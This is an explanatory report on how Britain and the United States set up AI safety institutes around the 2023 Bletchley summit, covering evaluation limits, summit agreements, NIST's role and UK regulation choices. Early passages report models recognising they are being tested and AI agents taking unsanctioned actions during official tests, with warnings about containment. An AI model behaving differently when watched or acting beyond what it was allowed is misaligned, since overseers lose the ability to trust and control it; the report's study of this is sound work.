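The institute's cyber tests came closer to a complete attack. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Two years earlier the institute had been testing models on problems meant for school students. Its testers had since learned to build much harder tests, and the models had improved enough to make those tests necessary.

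Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could do it, but give only a rough idea of how often it would, since the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%. A simulated network can also be easier to attack than a real one with people watching it. But for an early warning system, knowing that a model can succeed at least sometimes is already valuable. Testers were also still using the basic method of 2023, which was to choose a threat, build tasks, and try hard to make the model succeed.

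### Ruling them out

Had Claude Mythos Preview failed all ten attempts, the same calculation would have allowed a true success rate of up to about 31%. Even a much lower rate could matter. A model that succeeds 3% of the time will fail all of ten independent attempts about 74% of the time, and a tester may well conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts with the same model has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts would help the tester, but they take time, and a company may want to release its model in a few weeks.

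Repeated attempts also do not solve the problem of elicitation. If testers use the wrong instructions, running the test ten thousand times will only give them a very precise measurement of the wrong thing. The institute has become better at elicitation with practice, but so have people outside it who look for new ways to use models, and they can keep looking after the test ends.

Some models now also recognise tests. When testers examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, it sometimes said it thought they were testing it. This doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything, but testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test would continue outside it. Shevlane and colleagues had treated this as a future difficulty and proposed adding interpretability research to tests of behaviour. That would help if researchers could reliably read a model's internal calculations,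 but the institute had no method for doing so in 2023 and could not simply buy one.

Tests can also be too easy to find a model's limits. METR now measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it said that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the hardest task in a test takes a person two days, a tester can confirm that a model can do two-day tasks, but not that it would fail at a two-week task. This problem is more serious for the latest models than for those of 2023, most of which failed well before the hardest tasks.

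Stronger models have made the testing itself more dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions during official tests. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model could spread might allow it to do so. Testers have to give an agent real tools and some freedom to find out what it can do, and the more capable the agent is, the less sure they can be of containing it. An institute therefore needs secure facilities as well as well-designed tests. Security was a much smaller concern when the best agent could complete 4 of 12 tasks.

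The testing methods of 2023 could not rule out a dangerous ability in a capable model, and those of 2026 still can't, except in narrow cases. The easy cases are a model that can't add two numbers, which probably couldn't design a weapon, and a model that has already completed an attack. Most of the cases on which a government would want advice fall between these two.

### Judging harm in use

Harm in use also depends on who is using the model and what happens to its answers. Suppose two hospitals use the same chatbot to summarise patients' notes, and it leaves out an allergy once in 500 summaries. A careful doctor at one hospital who checks the original notes may catch every mistake, while a tired doctor at the other may catch none. No test of the model alone could reveal this difference in risk.

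The theory behind the early tests mostly left such cases out. Shevlane and colleagues excluded harm from models that do an important job badly, which they thought existing tests could handle. They also excluded risks that depend especially heavily on wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. These limits were reasonable for a research paper on extreme risks, but a public body has to answer for the harm people actually experience.

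The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Under the radar?* in July 2024 after reviewing the literature and speaking to developers, testing companies, academics and civil society groups. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute found that evaluations were useful but could not by themselves establish whether products and services built on foundation models were safe. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) similarly said that rankings, benchmarks and audits could not give assurances about how a system would perform in different fields.

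In its founding paper, the British institute had at least proposed to study effects on society partly after release, using data on how people used the models and reports of things going wrong. These sources would show better than a laboratory test whether the hospital's summaries were missing allergies. But hospitals and companies held most of that information, and the institute expected them to share it voluntarily. The institute could improve its hacking tests by hiring better engineers, but to evaluate the summaries it needed the hospital to count and report its mistakes.

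## What did governments announce in the week of the summit?

Between 26 October and 2 November 2023, governments promised two AI safety institutes, published a joint statement about the risks of AI, and agreed with the leading companies on a plan for testing new models. None of the international agreements was legally binding. The US institute was a new unit within an existing agency. The British institute was largely the Taskforce under a new name, with a narrower role and funding promised for longer.

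| Date | Announcement | Who made it | New, or an extension of something older |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Promise of a British institute | Rishi Sunak | Extended the Taskforce |
| 27 October | Company safety policies | Six companies, later seven | New documents, partly about existing practices |
| 30 October | Code of conduct for AI developers | The G7 | New text that built on older international principles |
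| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | New |
| 1 November | Plan for a US institute | The US government | New unit inside NIST |
| 2 November | Statement on safety testing | Ten countries, the European Union and nine companies | New, though three of the companies had promised Britain access in June |
| 2 November | Report on the state of the science | Britain, with the support of the countries at the summit | New |
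| 2 November | Launch of the British institute | The British government | The Taskforce, renamed and made permanent |

### Sunak's speech

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told an audience at the Royal Society that Britain would establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute", which would test new types of AI and share its work with other countries. He did not give a budget or opening date. He said Britain should not rush to regulate something it didn't yet understand. He also proposed an international statement on the risks of AI and a global panel of experts, and both followed within a week.

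Sunak overstated two things. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, but ARC Evals had already tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", but the Taskforce was still working to secure that access four days later.

### The companies' safety policies

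In September Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) names those six companies and Inflection, a smaller American developer. It lists nine areas the policies were meant to cover, including model evaluations, the security of model weights, and the sharing of information with governments.

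The most novel area was "responsible capability scaling". A company that adopts it decides in advance which dangerous abilities to watch for, whom to notify, and when to slow down or pause. For example, the company might promise to stop training if the model can break into a test network unaided, and to resume only once the company has better security. The promise is useful because the company makes it before having a valuable product to protect, but the company also chooses the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it.

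The government published a list of 42 practices the same day, and noted that companies did not have to follow them. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six companies' policies with the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They gave a company two points for each practice it clearly met and one for each it possibly met. Anthropic scored 82% of the maximum 84 points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. Microsoft referred readers to one that OpenAI was still writing.

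These scores measure companies' written statements, not their conduct. Anthropic lost points on training data, apparently because it thought the question was about its users' data. All six companies were credited with conducting research to advance AI safety, a practice the reviewers suspected was too vague to be a useful test. None of the six did particularly well on sharing information with governments. This was the most relevant finding for the British institute, which would depend on companies sharing information voluntarily.

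The government also released a survey that asked people in nine countries whom they would trust with overall responsibility for making sure AI is safe. An AI safety institute was the most popular choice in seven of the countries, but the institute the government launched six days later did not have that responsibility.

After the request for policies, sixteen companies agreed at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

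### The G7 code

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. The same day, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies that includes Britain, the United States and Japan, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists eleven actions. Under the first, developers should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, particularly before release. They should check whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, show harmful bias, or make copies of itself, among other risks. Other actions include publishing the results of red-teaming and guarding model weights against theft.

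The code is voluntary guidance, and the G7 governments took on few duties under it. They committed to developing proposals for monitoring whether organisations followed it, and left each country free to apply it differently. The code gives governments no particular role in testing, so a developer could meet its call for an outside test by hiring a private security firm, without any government seeing the results.

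### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers reported that "28 governments" had signed, which excludes the EU. Another list from the summit has 30 entries because it adds Mexico. Sunak said afterwards that every nation at the summit had signed, so either Mexico was an exception or one of the lists is wrong. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

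The governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. Getting both the United States and China to endorse this statement was an achievement, but the statement didn't require governments to agree on how likely a catastrophe was.

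The declaration sets out a two-part agenda. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop its own policies to deal with them. The policies would include tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability", which is the closest the declaration comes to mentioning an institute. A country could provide that capability without creating one, for example by hiring a few specialists for an existing regulator. The governments also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but did not require them to do anything.

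### The American announcement

Kamala Harris, the US vice president, gave a speech on AI at the American embassy in London the same day, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists the US institute first among seven initiatives. The institute would write guidelines and run evaluations from within NIST. The other initiatives included draft rules for the federal government's use of AI and a competition to detect fraudulent phone calls.

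At Bletchley Park, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, promised a formal partnership with the British institute, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), said the department "will establish" the body. Neither the press release nor the White House mentioned a budget. Britain already had a team when Harris and Raimondo announced the American plan.

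### The statement on safety testing

The testing statement came from a smaller meeting on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) and the European Union. It also names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

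Neither China nor any Chinese company backed the statement. Seventeen other countries that had supported the declaration a day earlier, including India and Brazil, did not back it either. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the governments that took part as "like-minded".

The participants divided safety testing between developers and governments. Developers would devise and run tests and deal with the problems they found. Governments recognised a growing role in making sure someone outside the company also tested frontier models before and after release. These tests would focus on national security, public safety and serious harm to society. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing staff, work towards common methods and share results where it was safe.

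Under the statement, governments would be involved in outside testing mainly for models built in their own countries. If a California company planned to sell a model in Britain and Singapore, the US government would see that outsiders tested it and might share the results with the other two governments. Britain would still be responsible for protecting its own citizens from the model, but the statement gave it no right to examine the model before it went on sale. The British institute therefore depended on the goodwill of American companies and the US government to examine most of the leading models.

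The wording also gave participants wide discretion. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in testing and "will plan to collaborate" with one another. The participants set no minimum period for testing, did not define a dangerous result, and did not say whether a developer should delay a release because of one. Britain issued the text as a chair's statement, which is the host's record of what a meeting concluded and does not bind governments as a treaty does.

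The British government described the result in stronger terms. Sunak called it "a historic agreement" in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. In his closing speech he welcomed the companies' agreement to give Britain deeper access to their models. A week later ministers told Parliament that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next version of their models, and had committed to letting the institute test models before release. These would be the most valuable promises of the week, but they are not in the testing statement. The companies may well have made them at the meeting, but without a published text nobody else could tell whether they had kept them.

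Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, welcomed the voluntary commitments but said they would "not be meaningful without more accountability". He was right that the statement provided none, but it did increase the number of companies that accepted outside testing. In June three companies had promised one government access, and now nine had publicly supported a role for governments in making sure outsiders tested their models. A company that later refused testing would have to explain why it had changed its position.

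### The Bengio report

Sunak had modelled his proposed expert panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. At the summit Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who already sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, to chair a report on the "state of the science" of frontier AI. According to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a group of academics would help him. Representatives of the participating countries would form a separate panel to advise them.

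The report would summarise existing research, identify gaps and come out before the next summit. It would not recommend policies, which probably made it easier for governments with very different views on regulation to support the project. Governments that disagreed about what to do next could still use a summary of the evidence on, for example, whether chatbots help novices make weapons.

The British institute would provide the report's secretariat, and the government expected the institute's own research to inform the report. This gave Bengio staff and a place to work, so he could start quickly. But part of his task was to review how well anyone could assess AI risks, which meant judging the kind of work the institute did. The academics and the international panel offered some protection against bias towards the institute, though Britain had chosen Bengio as chair and would run the secretariat.

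### The British institute's founding paper

Britain launched its institute on the last day of the summit and presented the founding paper to Parliament. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" by keeping governments informed, and it was not responsible for keeping AI safe. The government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and gave it no responsibility for decisions about releasing AI models.

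The first of the institute's three functions was evaluation. It would initially cover four areas (misuse, effects on society, safeguards and loss of control), and the government expected to add more as the institute grew. The remit included models whose weights anyone can download and, as in the declaration, harmful narrow systems.

The second function was research, to improve the evaluations and to find safer ways of building AI. The government wanted the institute to take on work that companies and universities were neglecting. The institute might, for example, study what happens when developers train new models on text that older models wrote.

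The third function was to exchange information with companies, researchers, other governments and the public, all on a voluntary basis. For example, a developer might discover a way around its chatbot's safeguards and suspect that it would also work on a competitor's chatbot. Competition law and the wish to protect trade secrets may discourage the two companies from discussing it, so the government thought the institute could act as a trusted intermediary and pass on the warning. The government also suggested a process for the public to report harm from AI systems already in use.

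The Taskforce's researchers formed the core of the institute, which also took over the Taskforce's safety research, evaluations, chair and advisory board. DSIT kept two other parts of the Taskforce's mission, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI, as ordinary policy work. These two parts had made up most of the April plan.

The companies had promised the Taskforce access to their models, but the government wrote only that it "will seek" the same access for the institute. The institute would get priority use of publicly funded supercomputers. It would also have a chief executive, whom the government had yet to recruit. The UK government also announced partnerships on testing with the US institute and with Singapore's government.

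The government counted the Taskforce's £100 million as its initial investment and claimed that no other country was spending as much on AI safety. Not all of the £100 million was originally intended for safety.

The government promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much. The founding paper doesn't give the 2024–25 figure. If inflation were 2% a year and the funding weren't adjusted for it, the final year's money would buy about 9% less than the same amount in 2024–25. A later government could also decide that the need had passed. Even so, the promise probably helped with recruitment, because researchers considering a large pay cut could now expect the job to outlast the summit.

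## Why did the United States put its institute inside a standards agency?

The Biden administration could set up an institute inside NIST without asking Congress for a law or a budget. Biden had just assigned NIST much of the relevant work in an executive order, and AI companies had little to fear from an agency that could not punish them. The government could therefore act within days, but the institute started with almost no money and no protection from the next president.

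### An agency that measures things

NIST dates from 1901 and keeps the country's official standards of measurement. For example, its chemists precisely measure the contents of jars of peanut butter, which NIST sells to food laboratories so that they can check their instruments. Its mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing. A company that shows NIST a faulty product doesn't risk a fine, so it has less reason to hide the fault than it would from a regulator.

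NIST was working on AI well before ChatGPT. It tested facial recognition and, at Congress's request, wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, which it finished in January 2023. The framework sets out four jobs for any organisation that builds or uses AI: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications might put someone in charge of the system, work out which applicants it could wrongly refuse, count how often that happens, and decide what to do about it.

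The framework is voluntary and covers every kind of AI. It doesn't contain a test for whether a language model could help with a cyberattack. NIST therefore had a method companies already knew, but little experience examining frontier models.

### From the Senate to the executive order

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would easily outmaneuver a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Congress did not pass the law needed to create a licensing agency.

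The White House relied on persuasion instead. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies on 4 May, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) from that day told companies they had a "fundamental responsibility" to make sure their products were safe before release. Seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on 21 July, and eight more joined them in September. *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* summarised the commitments as promises to test models rigorously, reduce their harmful capabilities and guard them against unauthorised release.

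In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich (2025) recalled that the companies had also agreed to let the government test their newest models before release. Raimondo's summary doesn't mention this, and the US institute signed its first formal access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, only in August 2024. Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025 but had no part in the 2023 negotiations, so he may have confused the 2023 commitments with the 2024 agreements.

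Reich is more persuasive on why the companies cooperated. They knew how quickly their models were improving, and a government test would let them say that they were not the only ones checking their models. It might also help protect them from liability after an accident. Reich concluded that the negotiations had not been difficult. He added that the institute's staff, like the British government, always stressed that they did not certify models as safe.

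*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which Biden signed on 30 October, gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance on testing. NIST had to produce procedures for red-teaming, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and add a companion on generative AI to its framework. It also had to help provide testbeds, facilities for running repeatable tests.

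Biden gave a similar job to the Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. It would build tools to check whether AI models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The department had classified knowledge and supercomputers that NIST lacked, so it was a plausible home for an institute that mainly tested for those threats. But NIST was better suited to writing public guidance that a hospital or a foreign government could use.

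### The duty to report

Biden also told the commerce secretary to make companies report on their most powerful models. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, so he didn't need a new law for this either. Companies would have to disclose what they were training, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They would also have to report how the model performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until NIST finished that guidance, they would report any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence events.

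This reporting requirement was the closest NIST's guidance came to having legal force. But it covered test results, so a company that ran few tests would have little to report. It also gave the government no power to stop a release.

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a novice make a weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such use. Since nobody can be sure what a model can do before training it, Biden set a provisional rule based on computing power. Companies had to report any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

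If all eight billion people on Earth did one such calculation every second, they would need about 400 million years to reach 10²⁶. Biden also required companies to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2023. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold in 11.6 days. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40% of full speed the cluster would need about a month.

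Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Probably no model on sale in October 2023 had crossed it, so the rule was aimed at the next generation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, Biden set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations, which the same cluster could reach in 17 minutes.

A threshold of this kind is useful because a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts. But the threshold is a crude guide to danger, since a model just below it may be as capable as one just above it, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Biden dealt with this by letting the commerce secretary revise the threshold.

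### Two days later, in London

The order did not mention an AI safety institute. Harris (2023) announced one in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her examples ranged from biological weapons to a pensioner who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. She called the companies' commitments an initial step and also wanted Congress to pass laws, so she was not offering the institute as a substitute for regulation.

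The White House said the institute would turn NIST's framework into practical tools and run evaluations itself. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as discrimination and watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. The Department of Commerce focused more on standards and on testing environments for researchers, which suggests it expected outsiders to do much of the testing.

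At Bletchley Park, Raimondo announced a consortium of universities, companies and non-profit organisations to support the institute. She told the audience she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*). NIST invited applications the next day, and a year later the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members. Standards bodies often work this way, because people are more likely to use a standard they helped to write. The consortium gave the institute expertise it could not have afforded, but also gave AI developers a say in how to test their products.

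Reich recalled that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute and that the department paid for it with "couch change" left in its budget. He joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, since Stanford had lent him. Araujo and colleagues put the institute's funding for 2024–25 at $10 million.

Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director in February 2024. Kelly came from the White House, where she had been one of the "driving forces" behind the executive order, as she put it in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. Reich, who arrived in April, was roughly the fifth person to join.

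### How far Britain prompted it

Britain announced its institute first. Sunak promised it on 26 October, six days before Harris promised the American one, and the White House mentioned Britain's "planned" institute in its own announcement. At the summit, Raimondo welcomed the British institute before she announced the American one. Reich gives the same order of events, and Araujo and colleagues write that people usually credit Britain with the model.

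But most of the US institute's work originated in Washington. Biden had already told NIST to write testing guidance and help provide testbeds, and Anthropic had asked Congress in April to pay for something similar. Officials probably didn't design all this in the six days after Sunak's speech, though they had been able to watch the Taskforce for six months.

None of these documents or recollections identifies who first suggested an American institute. Britain probably influenced the institute's name, its form and the date it was announced more than its tasks. Without the summit, NIST would still have had to write its guidance, but perhaps not through a separate institute with its own director.

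### The two institutes at birth

| Feature | British institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision; no law of its own | Commerce Department's decision, in support of an executive order; no law of its own |
| Parent body | DSIT, a policy department | NIST, a measurement agency |
| Money | £100 million initial investment, with a conditional promise of funding to 2030 | No dedicated funding at launch; $10 million for 2024–25 |
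| Staff | The Taskforce's team, probably 10 to 15 researchers | None of its own at launch; about a dozen by October 2024 |
| Access to models | Promised by three companies in June, with details still to settle | General promises on testing from 15 companies; formal agreements from August 2024 |
| Main product | Evaluations of frontier models | Guidelines and standards, with some evaluations |

The funding gap has lasted. The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the US institute in 2026, according to the budget notes in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, so the institute could receive less.

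NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the institute's 2026 budget at $11 million and the request for 2027 at $28 million, while the House Science Committee puts the request at $27 million. The officials count the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget as the institute's, whereas the committee treats about $1 million of it as a separate adjustment. The same request includes $5.5 million to modernise NIST's lifts, which is half the institute's 2026 budget.

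At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million, or roughly eight times the American budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the same ratio. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives almost six times, which is probably too low and may come from comparing pounds directly with dollars.

### What the next president could undo

Acting without Congress let the administration move quickly in the institute's first year. By November 2024, the US institute had a director, a staff, a formal partnership with Britain and a place in a new international network of ten members. In October 2024, Biden had issued a national security memorandum that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) called the institute's "formal charter", although a president can withdraw a memorandum as easily as an executive order.

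Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. This ended the duty to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Days later, he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the order (Federal Register, 2025).

The institute survived because it was part of the Commerce Department and did not depend on the order to exist. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. Lutnick made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Its 2027 budget request also mentions analysing Chinese models, spreading American AI abroad and promoting models that protect "free speech and American values".

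The British institute had no statute of its own either, yet it kept its main work through a change of government. The lack of a statute doesn't fully explain why the American institute was redirected, since the new president had rejected his predecessor's whole approach to AI. A statute would still have made the institute harder to redirect, because Congress could have fixed its duties. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives includes a section that would establish the centre in law.

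The testing continued, and in May 2026 CAISI announced renegotiated agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let the testers see more of what a model could do. The voluntary cooperation outlasted the reporting duty, which in 2023 had looked much firmer than the companies' promises.

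The institute's independence has suffered more. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. Burns's successor resigned within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared politicians would soften the findings, though others thought the institute might gain influence and money by being closer to the president.

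The Commerce Department also has powers over AI companies that NIST lacks. The department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and the institute's staff appear to have tested one of them days earlier. According to Transformer, their findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

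## Why did Britain build an institute instead of an AI regulator?

The British government had decided against a new AI regulator before it considered an institute. Its white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators. Rishi Sunak kept that policy in October, arguing that Britain had to understand the technology before writing laws for it. Ministers could set up the institute quickly because it needed no Act of Parliament, but without one it had no right to see a company's models. Three years later it still depended on the goodwill of the developers and, increasingly, of the US government.

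### The white paper

DSIT's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out the government's plan for existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions that harm them. For example, the medical devices regulator would deal with an AI tool that misread X-rays. Ministers planned no new law at first, though they expected to require regulators to take account of the principles later.

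This works reasonably well for a tool with one job, but a foundation model can be used in many fields. If a developer discovered that its new model could write working malware, no British regulator would have been responsible for the model itself. Ministers discussed foundation models in the white paper but thought it too early to write rules specifically for them.

Ritchie and colleagues trace the preference for existing regulators to at least 2018, when a House of Lords committee judged that existing regulation was enough. In 2021 the government said it would also consider new rules for AI across the whole economy. But in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, it asked regulators to concentrate on high risks instead of hypothetical ones, and to try guidance and voluntary measures first.

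Ministers were still deciding how to regulate AI when they launched the institute. In September 2023 they told Parliament that they had set up a central team to monitor AI risks and look for gaps in regulation. More than 400 people and organisations had responded to the white paper, and ministers delayed their reply to take account of the summit. When they replied in February 2024, they accepted that every country would eventually need laws to deal with AI, once it understood the risks better.

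### Sunak's argument

Sunak gave his reasons in the speech of 26 October in which he promised the institute. Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak reveals UK will establish world's first AI safety institute* reports the main points, which amount to this argument:

1. A government can't write sensible laws for something it doesn't understand.
2. The British government doesn't yet understand what the newest AI models can do.
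3. The developers don't fully understand it either, and they shouldn't be the only people testing their models.
4. A public institute can test the models and supply the missing knowledge.
5. The government should therefore build the institute first and leave laws until later.

He also said that Britain wanted to encourage innovation, not stifle it. This reason would count against new rules even if ministers understood AI perfectly.

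The second and third premises were largely true in 2023, when even specialist testers could not show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. The first is true of some laws and false of others. A ban on models that give a novice serious help with a biological weapon would have required someone to define and measure "serious help", which nobody could do reliably. Parliament could instead have required any company training a very large model to tell the government, hand over its test results and give the institute a month's access before release. Its drafters would not have needed to know what the model could do, because the purpose of the law would have been to find out. Companies have to file annual accounts for much the same reason. Joe Biden imposed a reporting duty on the developers of large models four days after Sunak spoke.

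Ignorance is therefore a good reason to delay detailed safety rules, but a poor reason to delay disclosure duties. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because an institute without a right of access learns only what companies choose to show it, and they are most likely to hold back a model that is commercially sensitive, behind schedule or alarming. If a company shares nine of its ten models, the one it withholds may be the one the government most needs to see.

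Britain still had respectable reasons to delay legislating. A disclosure law has to define which models it covers, and a limit based on computing power, like Biden's, goes out of date. A legal duty can also make companies more guarded. Engineers who trust the institute might volunteer a version of the model without safeguards, whereas a company's lawyers might hand over only what the law required. And Britain could apply the law only to companies that did business there, and those companies might respond by launching their products in Britain late. These are better arguments for a short law that ministers can easily revise than for having no law.

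Delay is also risky, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, whereas Parliament can amend a bad law. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, told the Communications and Digital Committee that Britain had had "the luxury of 12 years" between the first IVF birth and its law on embryology, and would not have that long for AI. Sunak didn't say how much the government would need to understand before it legislated. Since companies release new models every few months, some of that understanding will always be out of date.

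Some people were already suggesting that companies should be forced to hand over their code, according to *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers* (Stickings, 2023). The government also published papers that day warning that AI could help cybercriminals and terrorists by 2025. Ministers were evidently willing to warn the public before they thought they knew enough to place duties on developers.

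### What the critics wanted

Markus Anderljung and colleagues had made the fullest case for regulating the developers in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. They gave three reasons why frontier models were hard to govern. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers struggle to stop people misusing a model once it is deployed. And the abilities spread quickly, because others can steal a model, copy it or build a similar one.

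The group proposed that experts develop safety standards, that developers register and report on their most advanced models, and that governments make sure developers comply. Governments might empower an authority to fine companies that broke the rules, or require a licence to release a frontier model or even to train one. The first standards would require developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it afterwards.

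Registration would have directly addressed Sunak's problem by giving the government information it lacked. Licensing was harder to justify in 2023 because officials would have needed a way to tell safe models from dangerous ones, and the available tests could not do this. A licensing authority would have had to reject nearly every applicant or approve models on weak evidence.

Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can afford a department to handle applications and a start-up with twenty people can't. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, acknowledged this danger. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor, warned the Lords in September of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself. Jade Leung, one of Anderljung's co-authors, joined the Taskforce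 that autumn, though it lacked the powers she had argued for.

In an interim report at the end of August, MPs on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance and made a more modest request, for a "tightly-focused" AI bill in the King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws. They feared that the EU and the United States would otherwise set the rules and Britain would have to follow them. The bill would have given legal backing to the white paper's approach, for example by requiring regulators to have regard to its principles. Sunak's government left it out of the King's Speech on 7 November, five days after the summit.

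The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI, was more worried about the people whom existing regulators didn't reach. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), it pointed out that no regulator fully covered large parts of the economy, including recruitment. A job applicant rejected by a faulty screening program may not know that software made the decision, and may have nobody suitable to complain to if she finds out. Even an institute that tested frontier models well would do little for her. The organisation also thought that existing regulators needed more money and powers, and that developers of foundation models should have to report to the government.

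### Why ministers chose an institute

The government's lack of knowledge about AI explains why ministers wanted an institute, but not why they had no AI regulator. They had preferred to rely on existing regulators since well before anyone in government was worried about GPT-4. Sunak's argument may have been sincere, but it was a new justification for an existing policy.

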